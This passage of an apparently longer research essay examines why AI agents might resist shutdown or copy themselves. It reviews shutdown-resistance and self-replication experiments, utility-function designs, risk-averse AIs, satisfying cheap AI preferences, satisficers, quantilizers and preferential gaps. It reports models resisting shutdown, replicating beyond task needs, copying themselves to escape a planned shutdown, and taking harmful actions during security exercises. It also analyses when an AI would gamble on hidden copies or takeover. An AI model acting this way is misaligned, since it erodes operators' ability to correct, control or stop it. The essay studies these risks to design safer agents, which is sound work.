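| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

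Rajamanoharan and Nanda also gave the clarified instructions to o3 and o4-mini, and both models complied in all 500 or more runs. They concluded that the original instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown had conflicted, and that it had been unclear to the models which took priority. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, its written reasoning mentioned a need to complete the task or save its progress. A participant in a one-week project at the training organisation BlueDot later repeated part of the work, with 100 runs for each version of the instructions. In those runs, o4-mini resisted about 15 per cent of the time with Palisade's instructions and never with the clarified ones.

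The last row of the table is the most relevant to tasks that can be finished. Bostrom's paperclip agent would have a reason to keep running after finishing, so that it could check its work. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown every time after submitting their answers. They may have had nothing to gain from more checking by then, so the result doesn't prove that they lacked that reason. But it fits the idea that they resisted shutdown to complete the task rather than to survive.

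A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this, since staying on is useful to an agent with work to do. Clear instructions may override that reasoning without removing it. Another commenter distinguished a reason to finish the present job from a general tendency to preserve oneself. That distinction matters for copying because a reason that comes from the present job should disappear when the job is done, as long as the agent hasn't drifted towards some other goal.

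The test has weaknesses. Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not comply with the original version, and in 89 per cent of such runs in the version with advance notice. Thorstad added that Palisade had studied only one task, with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

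In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with newer models and more ordinary work. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming tasks and asked seven models to continue from there. They used 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recordings of developers at work), and varied the wording and timing of the request, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from the operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

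Models that did not comply often cited unfinished work. Depending on the collection, 12 to 26 per cent of these responses put the task ahead of the request, and another 5 to 14 per cent described the work as nearly done. In one case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine but still asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its completed repair. In all three collections, models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, as we would expect if the task was their reason for continuing.

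These explanations aren't firm evidence of motives, because a separate model sorted them into categories and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. Many of those on Terminal-Bench called the request suspicious. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking who had sent the request, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from zero to 23 per cent for Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen, so some apparent resistance may be distrust of an anonymous message.

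### The ability to copy and a reason to copy

None of these shutdown experiments measured copying. Experiments that did have mostly tested whether an agent can copy itself, not whether its task gives it a reason to. In the main experiment of *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, researchers at Fudan University told 32 AI systems to create a running copy of themselves and gave each one ten attempts. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70 per cent of their attempts. Models with better scores on general tests tended to succeed more often. Because copying was the assigned task, these figures measure only ability.

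The ability has since improved. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agent tested succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. However, that agent copied another model's weights, so it made a helper agent rather than a copy of itself.

The Fudan researchers also described a case in which they did not explicitly tell an agent to replicate. They told the agent, which was built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to read a file about an upgrade and to try to keep the system running and preserve its processes. According to the file, the upgrade would permanently shut down the old version, which was the agent itself, because it might replicate. The agent put a copy of itself on another server. The researchers presented this as spontaneous replication caused by a conflict between the agent's goal and what humans wanted. A simpler reading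 is that the assignment gave the agent a reason to copy itself, since a copy was one way to keep the system running.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents replicate more than a task requires, as distinct from whether they can replicate at all. The researchers ran 21 models as agents on a cluster like those that run commercial online services, with ten trials of each model in each setting. In the first setting, the agent was itself a service with too many incoming requests, and the task was complete once it had brought its load back to a healthy level. Nobody told it to replicate, although starting more instances of itself was an obvious solution. The researchers counted how often an agent started more replicas than the task required.

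Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both replicated and completed this finite task in all ten trials. Claude started 20 replicas in total and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen started 66 and exceeded it every time. Across both settings, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

They also compared models with and without a period of written reasoning before each action. Qwen3-32B exceeded the requirement in eight of ten trials with reasoning and in all ten without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in five trials with reasoning and seven without. One explanation they offered is that reasoning makes a model more confident that the task is complete, so it doesn't keep adding replicas out of doubt. If so, the extra replicas come from uncertainty, like the extra tests in Bostrom's example. But the difference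 was only two trials for each model, and a model that misjudged how many replicas it needed would be counted the same way.

With an added instruction not to use the cluster's resources, o4-mini replicated in two trials instead of nine. With a further warning that a failing agent would be shut down and replaced, it replicated in three trials, and its total number of replicas rose from two to ten. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but ten trials are weak evidence for that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no replicas under either set of instructions.

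In the second setting, the agent had to keep a service continuously available while an automated process removed running instances to save resources. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never exceeded the requirement in the first setting, now did so in nine trials out of ten. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed in the opposite direction, from ten trials to none. Zhang and colleagues attributed the rise in the Claude models to the threat of termination, but the task had also changed. An agent can finish restoring a healthy load, but it has to keep maintaining continuous availability, and every spare replica makes an interruption less likely. The agents may have made extra copies because of this requirement rather than because they were in danger themselves.

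An end point also limits only what an agent has to achieve, not the means it may use. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during security exercises. It found that the models had taken harmful actions to complete the exercise they were given, and it found no sign of any goal beyond that.

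## Goals that can be fully satisfied

Many goals require an agent to reach a certain level and then maintain it, unlike a task that stays finished once it is done. An agent that orders supplies for a clinic might have to keep at least a thousand doses of a vaccine in stock and have no use for more. Once it has enough, it doesn't need copies to order extra doses. Such a goal may still leave the agent with other reasons to copy itself, depending on the exact shape of its utility function and what else it wants.

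### Linear, bounded and satiable utility

Suppose each instance of an agent produces one unit of output. With linear utility, every unit adds the same amount, say 0.1. With the bounded function u = 1 − e^(−n), where n is the number of instances, each unit adds less than the one before, and total utility approaches 1. With satiable utility, the total stops rising at some point, here after one unit.

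| Instances | Linear | Bounded | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.865 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.982 | 1 |

If each copy has a downside of 0.05, the linear agent makes a net gain of 0.05 from every copy and never stops. If the downside were 0.2, it would never make one. It would stop after making some copies only if the downside grew, for example because hardware became scarcer.

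The bounded agent loses 0.05 for each copy it makes. It gains 0.233 from a second instance and 0.086 from a third, but a fourth would add only 0.032, so it stops at three instances. If copying involved no loss, the agent would never stop, because another copy always adds something. Even so, reducing the loss has a fairly small effect. At 0.001 per copy, a fiftieth of the original loss, the agent stops at seven instances.

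An upper limit on utility doesn't guarantee a small number of copies, though. If the function were u = 1 − e^(−0.01n), utility would approach its limit a hundred times more slowly, and if each copy also subtracted 0.0001, the agent would maximize its net utility by running about 460 instances.

The satiable agent has no use for a second unit, so it gains nothing from a copy's output, but it may still want a backup. If a single instance has a 20 per cent chance of being lost before it produces anything, one independent backup reduces the chance of losing both to 4 per cent. This adds 0.16 to expected utility, more than the 0.05 that making a backup subtracts. A second backup would add only 0.032, so making it would reduce expected utility overall. If the operators can be relied on to restart a lost instance, the agent has little reason to arrange its own backup.

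A backup becomes more valuable when the agent has to maintain the level for a long time. A single instance with a 20 per cent risk of being lost each year has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Two such instances have a 66 per cent chance of keeping the work going for that long if a survivor replaces its lost partner at the end of each year. A goal that requires only a limited amount of something can therefore still give the agent a lasting reason to have a copy.

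### When too much is as bad as too little

A homeostatic goal is to keep something close to a set level. The word comes from physiology, where homeostasis means the regulation of quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar. An agent with a satiable goal is indifferent to a surplus, whereas an agent with a homeostatic goal wants to avoid a surplus as much as a shortage of the same size.

Suppose the target is three units, each instance produces one, and the utility function is u = −(n − 3)², where n is the number of units produced. One instance gives a utility of −4, two give −1, three give 0 and four give −1. An agent that starts alone makes two copies and then stops, even if copying uses no resources, because a fourth instance would lower its utility. Under the linear, bounded and satiable goals, the agent never had this kind of reason to avoid making a copy. This goal could cause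 trouble if the operators started a fourth instance themselves, since the agent would then want one of the four to stop producing.

The penalty for excess applies only to copies that add to the regulated quantity. Suppose an agent has to keep a laboratory at exactly 20 degrees, and its utility falls with the square of the error. A copy that only reads a thermometer adds no heat. If each instance has its own thermometer and their errors are independent with a variance of 1, averaging the readings of n instances reduces the expected loss from measurement error to 1/n. This loss shrinks with each added instance but never reaches zero, so the agent would keep adding observers if copying used no resources.

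Allowing a tolerance removes most of this reason to copy. If any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees gives a utility of 1 and any other gives 0, a single instance aiming for 20 would miss the range about 4.6 per cent of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. A second instance reading the thermometer would reduce that to about 0.5 per cent. This would add 0.041 to expected utility, so the agent would do without the second instance if running it reduced utility by 0.05. A designer who wants few copies should therefore specify a comfortable range instead of an exact point.

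### One open-ended want among many

So far each agent has had a single goal, but training may well produce agents with many. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this makes satiable goals a poor protection (*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

Their example of a satiable want is oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone who has enough air doesn't usually keep stockpiling oxygen canisters. Most people also want to make the world better, and they could keep doing so for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. Together, the two wants are insatiable, because there is always more to do for the second. An AI might have a hundred wants that a single power station would satisfy, but if it also had one that nothing would satisfy, it would have a use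 for all the resources it could get.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a goal that looks satiable can turn out to be open-ended, as in Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips, if the agent is never certain it has succeeded or wants to defend the result forever. They argue that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied.

Suppose an agent has a satiable want worth 1, which one instance satisfies, and a weak open-ended want that adds 0.001 for every instance. If making copies has no downside, the agent never stops making them, although it already has nearly everything it cares about. If each copy also subtracts 0.05, the agent does not make even one. The objection therefore holds for resources the agent can get without giving anything up, but is much weaker when it must give something up to get them.

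### What the agent could lose by expanding

An agent that copies itself without permission also risks losing the utility it already has. Suppose the bounded agent has three authorised instances, giving it a utility of 0.950, and could start a hundred more on stolen hardware. If it succeeds, its utility rises almost to 1. If the operators catch it and shut down every instance, its utility falls to 0. It should refuse if the chance of getting caught is above 5 per cent. The linear agent's utility would rise from 0.3 to 10.3 if it succeeded, so it should accept a risk of up to 97 per cent.

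Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI with an uncertain chance of overpowering humanity has less motive for conflict than a very powerful one, and suggested building systems that people could satisfy with few resources. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon described an AI that has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape and a better chance of a small reward if it cooperates. Whether it tries to escape depends on how much more it values the universe than the reward.

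One of Salamon's examples was an AI that wants copies of a particular genome for their own sake, with utility equal to the number of copies up to some maximum. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of the whole universe. It prefers the gamble if reaching the maximum would take the whole universe. So an agent whose final goal is to have copies can still have no reason to take risks for more of them, if the maximum is low.

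In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) proposed training AIs to approximate the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning the AI the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing, and the AI thinks its developers are 51 per cent likely to pay what they promise. The AI would then cooperate for about $394, whereas an AI with linear utility would demand about half the universe or more. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

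That function has an upper limit but no lower one, which makes losses far more important than gains. Thornley and MacAskill describe such an AI that wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. If a backup copy were the best protection against such a loss, this agent would have a strong reason to make one. The upper limit removes most of the value of extra output, but a designer also needs to limit how bad a loss can be in order to make protection against losses less valuable. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a small payment would often let the AI reduce the damage from a catastrophe, which it values almost as much as preventing one.

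The agent with mixed wants can be used to test the objection. Suppose its operators satisfy the want worth 1 until they catch it making copies, and that each successful copy adds 0.001. To make a hundred copies, the agent should accept up to about a 9 per cent risk of getting caught. For a thousand it should accept 50 per cent, and for a million 99.9 per cent. A very weak want can outweigh everything else if it is linear and the agent can act on a large enough scale. But if the second want were bounded and could never add more than 0.1 in total, the acceptable risk would never exceed about 9 per cent, however many copies the agent made.

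One open-ended want is therefore not enough to make an agent gamble. Its choice also depends on whether that want has an upper limit and how likely the agent is to get caught. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is strongest for superintelligence, their main concern, because the chance of getting caught may be close to zero and the possible gain enormous. If operators can still find an agent and shut it down, a satisfied want gives the agent something to lose by misbehaving.

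The fact that such an agent would give up very little by leaving people alone doesn't give it a reason to do so. Yudkowsky argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so sparing it would reduce the sunlight available to a superintelligence by only that fraction. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. The prospect of losing the deposit does give the agent a reason to cooperate, for as long as its operators can take the deposit away.

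In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives might turn down chances to seek power. But he calls relying on this extremely dangerous and shares their alarm that people might have to try it.

### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

If unsatisfied wants give an AI a reason to work against its developers, the developers could satisfy the ones that are easy to satisfy. Alex Mallen (2026), in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, proposed doing this for wants that training produced by accident. The leading candidate is a desire for high reward, the score that training gives a model for its behaviour. Mallen compares such wants to hunger, which is not a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would lie or steal for food only if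 they had no other way to eat.

The main example is Alex, an imaginary AI from a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the story, Alex sometimes cheats to get more reward. Its developers punish the cheating they notice, which teaches Alex to cheat more carefully, and it eventually takes over. In Mallen's version, the developers ask Alex what it wants and run experiments to find out. They learn that Alex wouldn't give up a sure reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 0.

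Alex wants the developers to calculate the change to its weights that a reward of 1 would produce, but doesn't care whether they use the changed weights. They can therefore do the calculation after each task and set the result aside. They do so unless they have caught Alex undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work. Mallen concedes that so specific a motive is unlikely to arise naturally. It serves to illustrate a more general procedure:

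1. Choose a task like those the AI will do in normal use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for an AI that gets caught misbehaving, such as no payment or an average reward.
3. Choose a "satiation fraction", for example 0.99. A higher fraction puts more weight on safety and less on usefulness.
4. Find a cheap payment S that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise. The developers may add a bonus for good work to S. They must be honest about the choice and deliver whatever the AI chooses.
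5. Repeat this for different tasks until S is predictable, and check it again from time to time.
6. In normal use, give the AI S as long as it appears to cooperate.

The choice in step 4 imitates the choice between cooperation and subversion. An AI that accepts S has shown that it prefers a certain payment to a 1 per cent risk of losing it, at least when the developers set the odds. If copying itself without permission would put S at risk, it should refuse to do so for the same reason. This protection covers only wants that the developers could have satisfied cheaply, and not, for instance, a desire to do harm or to influence the version of the model that does the company's most important work.

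The procedure also assumes that the AI's want starts over with each task. Mallen contrasts this with an AI that wants its weights stored permanently. Developers can't test that want repeatedly, because in the end they either keep the weights or they don't, so they would have to rely on what the AI tells them or on the choices it makes in hypothetical cases. But satisfying such an AI is an especially good way to discourage copying, because if it believes that the developers will keep its weights, it no longer needs to hide a copy elsewhere to preserve them.

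Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. An AI might doubt that the developers will keep their promises, or fear that admitting to seeking reward will make them trust it less. When Mallen tried a simple version on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It is hard to tell whether these denials were accurate.

### Where the proposal could fail

In theory, if an AI's unintended wants are all easy to satisfy and its developers satisfy them, it will not try to take over unless its chance of success is greater than the satiation fraction multiplied by its confidence that the developers will give it what it wants. With a fraction of 0.99 and 90 per cent confidence, the threshold is about 89 per cent. Mallen identifies three ways this could fail.

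An AI with a goal that can be fully satisfied may also have other wants that are hard to satisfy. Thornley and MacAskill raise the same problem for paying AIs in "points", a score that developers control. An AI could be risk-averse about points and still want paperclips without limit, so offering it many points might not stop it from rebelling. They recommend training the AI to value each extra unit of real resources, such as money and computing power, less than the last. Pursuing nearly any goal takes such resources, so they expect this training to restrict the AI's other wants too. An AI that still valued every extra paperclip equally, and knew that more money bought proportionally more of them, would have a reason to take gambles that its training had discouraged.

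This answers the objection from mixed preferences only if training affects everything the AI wants. The AI's caution about small sums would also have to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a small model trained on low stakes chose the cooperative option at astronomical stakes around 65 per cent of the time, up from 2.45 per cent before training. The increase is large, but the model is still far from reliable.

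Second, the approach may fail because the AI is very confident of success. Mallen doubts that a vastly superhuman AI would accept human control unless it were mostly aligned. A weaker AI might simply overestimate its chances. Developers might not discover this from its choices in the experiments, because they tell it the odds, whereas in real life it would have to judge for itself how likely its operators were to find a hidden copy.

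The third is that the AI may not believe the developers. They control almost everything it sees, so it might suspect they had planted its memory of past payments. Salamon noted that people may break their promises or lose the ability to keep them, and that small promises they can keep quickly are easier to trust. If an AI thinks it has only a 60 per cent chance of being paid, the threshold falls to about 59 per cent.

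Satisfying the wants that are easy to satisfy could also make the AI more dangerous. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motivations are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious in ways its developers don't intend. Once the developers satisfy the 90 per cent, the AI behaves almost as if it were entirely ambitious, because its ambitions drive most of its remaining behaviour. Similarly, people who no longer have to struggle for food may have more time to organise a rebellion.

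The easily satisfied wants still give the AI some reason to avoid risks, because it would lose what the developers give it if they caught it. When it sees no risk, little restrains its ambitious wants. Such an AI might never try to copy itself to a closely watched server, but do so at once on a machine it believed nobody was watching. Mallen accepts that this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy an AI's wants. Before satisfying them, developers need some confidence that nearly all the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to establish than finding a few that are.

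### Whether a satisfied AI would work less hard

People who commented on drafts of Mallen's proposal disagreed most about its effect on usefulness. A desire for reward may keep an AI trying after its code has failed the same tests ten times. An AI that has already secured nearly all the reward it wants may give up sooner. Developers could try to train it to work harder, but that might make it care more about the bonus and less about losing its basic reward, which would then no longer keep it safe.

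Thornley and MacAskill think this worry comes from reading too much into a utility function. If an agent gains more utility from going from $10 to $11 than from $1,000 to $1,001, we can infer which gambles it prefers, but not how hard it will work for the extra dollar. Rich people often work less for a dollar because they dislike the effort. An AI indifferent to effort would not have that reason to slow down.

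Mallen suggests that a loss of effort might be a good sign. An AI that pursued reward single-mindedly should still work as hard as it could for the bonus, so one that slackens may not pursue reward consistently enough to take over to get more of it. Satisfaction might also improve work that is hard to check, since an AI that no longer cares about its score has less reason to make poor work look good.

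An agent that is indifferent to effort will work for a tiny bonus, but it will also copy itself for a tiny bonus if copying has no downside for it. A bonus for each extra document translated, for example, would give a satisfied agent a reason to want more translators. Developers could avoid this by leaving out the bonus, as Mallen suggests for AIs that are helpful for other reasons, or by basing it on the quality of a fixed amount of work.

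Wages raise a similar problem. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every instance, in case instances don't care about money paid to other instances. If they do care, an agent could gain by copying itself, since each copy would earn another wage. The developers would have to refuse to pay for any instance they had not started themselves.

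## Agents that settle for a good enough result

An agent may want as much of something as possible and still not search for the best way to get it, like someone who rents the first decent flat they see. Such an agent is limited by the rule it uses to choose between plans. Arbital's *Limited AGI* calls research on such rules "mild optimization" and describes it as a very general way of limiting an AI.

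Suppose an agent has to transcribe a hundred recorded interviews, and its utility is the number it transcribes correctly. It can choose from ten plans. The right-hand column shows how often experienced staff would choose each plan for a job like this.

| Plan | Expected number right | How often staff would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Leave the work undone | 0 | 4% |
| B. Run old speech software and check nothing | 60 | 15% |
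| C. Work alone and check nothing | 75 | 25% |
| D. Work alone and check a sample | 85 | 30% |
| E. Work alone and check everything | 90 | 15% |
| F. Build a separate program to check the work | 92 | 6% |
| G. Ask a human proofreader to check the work | 93 | 4% |
| H. Start one copy | 94 | 0.9% |
| I. Start ten copies | 97 | 0.09% |
| J. Start a thousand copies on other people's machines | 99 | 0.01% |

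A maximiser would choose plan J, although ten copies do almost as well as a thousand.

### Satisficers

A satisficer works out each plan's expected utility and accepts any plan that reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90, plans E to J are all acceptable, so the agent needs another way to choose among them. If it takes the first acceptable plan on the list, it chooses E and works alone. If it picks an acceptable plan at random, it has an even chance of copying itself. With a threshold of 95, only I and J are acceptable, so it has to make copies.

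When the agent picks at random, its chance of copying itself also depends on how finely the list divides the plans. Suppose we replaced plan I with a separate plan for each number of copies from two to a hundred, all scoring at least 90. Then 101 of the 104 acceptable plans would involve copying.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable agents generalises this point. In the earlier example of the files, a maximiser copies itself under four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 5 picks at random between two acceptable outcomes. In four of the assignments, one of these involves a copy, so the agent copies itself half the time. In the other two, both involve a copy, so it always copies itself. Averaged over all six, the satisficer copies itself two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser. An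 agent that accepts all three outcomes also copies itself two-thirds of the time, so lowering the standard doesn't change the average.

The proof relies on two properties of the satisficer's rule. First, the rule depends only on utilities, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their chances of selection. Second, a set of outcomes is at least as likely to include the agent's choice as any smaller set within it. So if a utility function makes the satisficer favour the outcome without a copy, we can rearrange the utilities to make it favour one of the others. If power means being able to reach more outcomes, most rearrangements leave the satisficer at least as likely to choose an outcome that requires power as one that does not.

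This applies to agents that choose an outcome and then act to bring it about. A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon dies, but one who picks a final screen at random and plays to reach it will usually have to survive the first level.

Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged goals applies here too. If we know that the agent's goal is to produce correct transcripts, we can identify the acceptable plans on the list directly. The theorem is more relevant when nobody knows what goal the agent has acquired in training. The theorem also doesn't cover a satisficer that breaks ties in favour of plans without copies, because that rule depends on more than utility.

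### Building a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out another way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. If U is the agent's utility and E stands for expected value, then

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

When a maximiser and an otherwise equal satisficer choose differently, the maximiser's choice has the higher expected utility. A satisficer can therefore expect to reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, and if it can easily rewrite its own code, this may be simpler than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed safeguards, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

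Suppose we add plan K, which is to build a maximiser and give it the interviews. The maximiser would carry out plan J, so K also scores about 99 and is acceptable. The maximiser is a helper agent because it follows a different rule from the satisficer, but it would make a thousand copies of itself. A commenter on Armstrong's post warned that such a "minion" might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had met its goal.

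But plan E is acceptable too, so the argument doesn't show that a satisficer would choose K. Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its threshold. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, which meets the threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

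Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a complete strategy in advance and stick to it. She would then turn down the 9 paperclips, just as a maximiser would. If several strategies reached the threshold, she could still choose among them in her own way. The pressure to become a maximiser arises when the agent can't reach its threshold by making acceptable choices one at a time. The transcribing agent isn't under this pressure if its threshold is 90, because it can reach 90 by working alone and checking everything.

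An agent with a threshold for expected utility can also accept strange gambles. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it meets a threshold of 9 even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that cared about only the first nine paperclips would reject the gamble, and so would one that followed Arbital's rule of filling the cauldron with at least 95 per cent probability. Armstrong considered requiring the AI never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold again, but concluded that it might then blind itself or switch itself off to avoid learning anything that would lower its expected utility.

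### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that also takes into account how normal a plan is. The designer gives it a fraction q and a trusted distribution of plans, such as the choices experienced staff make. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and, starting from the best, collects them until their combined probability in the trusted distribution reaches q. It then picks one of the collected plans at random, weighted by their probabilities in that distribution.

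With q at 0.1, the agent takes plans J, I, H and G, which together have a probability of 5 per cent, and then five of plan F's six percentage points. Scaling these up to 100 per cent gives F a 50 per cent chance, G a 40 per cent chance and the three copying plans (H, I and J) a combined 10 per cent chance.

Let P(x) be the probability of plan x in the trusted distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The collected plans have a total probability of q, so the agent has to divide each by q to make them add up to 1. That gives Q(x) = P(x)/q for a plan wholly inside the top fraction, less for a plan on the boundary and zero for the rest. For every plan, then,

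Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q.

Adding up all the plans that involve copying shows that their total probability also rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

| q | Chance of copying | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 76.9 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 91.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 92.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94.3 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 99 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.2 adds more than fourteen correct interviews. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds only three more and makes copying certain. The copying plans score highest here, so their probability rises as fast as the bound allows as q falls. If they scored below E, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would never choose them.

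Copying stays rare as long as its probability in the trusted distribution is much smaller than q. The agent is also unlikely to build Armstrong's maximiser if the staff would almost never build one. But people who run online services routinely start extra instances. If a fifth of trusted plans involved copying and q were 0.1, the upper bound on the probability of copying would be 200 per cent, so it would not limit copying.

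The bound also applies only to a single draw. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of copying itself on each job has an 88 per cent chance of doing so at least once in twenty jobs. If the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the bounds for the steps multiply, so with q at 0.1 a three-step sequence can be up to a thousand times as likely as in the trusted distribution.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random draw is probably safe, but a determined search for the best-looking apple might turn up the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions should come from. A designer can't solve this by giving every plan the same probability. If each of the ten plans had a probability of 10 per cent, a quantilizer with q at 0.3 would always copy itself, and Turner and Tadepalli's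 theorem covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. How to choose the threshold is also an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents that learn from rewards, and leaves open when such an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

### Preferential gaps

Someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may be indifferent between them. If so, adding chocolate chips, which they like, to the mint should make them choose the mint. If they still can't choose, they have a preferential gap between pistachio and mint. They prefer mint with chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint.

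In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) uses such gaps to stop agents from resisting shutdown. He proposes training an agent to have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but not between lives of different lengths. He defines preference in behavioural terms: an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

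An agent that resisted shutdown at random would be no use. But a real-world agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options leaves some chance of every possible length of time before shutdown. Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change the odds between them. Similarly, if a wheel decided which ice cream you got and you had no preference between the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

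In Thornley's main example, an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down before it can make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 10 per cent. It can expect 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so a maximiser resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the two options separately for each length of life. If shutdown comes early, the agent makes one paperclip by allowing it and none by resisting. If shutdown comes late, the agent makes three by allowing it and two by resisting. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it.

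Such an agent has no reason to spend resources on a copy that would only help it escape shutdown. It may still want copies to get more done, but Thornley replies that exact copies would have the same gaps in their preferences and so would also accept shutdown. It could also want a backup in case of a crash, because he defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, which a crash is not, and his agents can make an effort to avoid other accidents. It might even build a helper in advance to resist shutdown if a coin toss went well. In his example, it builds the helper if that is free, but not if it costs a dollar.

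### Gaps over the number of instances

Thornley develops the idea only for shutdown. He compares it to a view in population ethics on which we can rank populations only if they are the same size, and notes that gaps in preference might be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within a context but not between contexts. For copying, the agent would have preferences only between outcomes with the same number of running instances.

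Suppose first that the agent knows exactly how many instances of itself each of the ten plans will lead to. Plans A to G all leave one instance, and G is the best of them. H, I and J lead to other numbers, so the agent has no preference between them and G. It picks at random from the four, and if the odds are equal, it has a 75 per cent chance of copying itself. That is higher than the chance for the satisficer with a threshold of 90.

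The result changes if the number of instances is uncertain and copying uses up some of the work produced. The operators might start a second instance themselves or delete one that the agent has started. In the table below, one instance produces 10 units of work, two produce 18, and making a copy uses up one unit.

| Choice | If one instance runs | If two instances run | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
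| Don't copy | 10 units (90% likely) | 18 units (10% likely) | 10.8 |
| Copy | 9 units (10% likely) | 17 units (90% likely) | 16.2 |

A maximiser makes the copy, but an agent with gaps does not, because however many instances end up running, it would have done one more unit of work if it hadn't given up that unit to make the copy. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up work to avoid copies. If the operators were about to start a second instance and the agent could prevent it by giving up one unit of work, it would let them go ahead, whereas an agent averse to copies might interfere.

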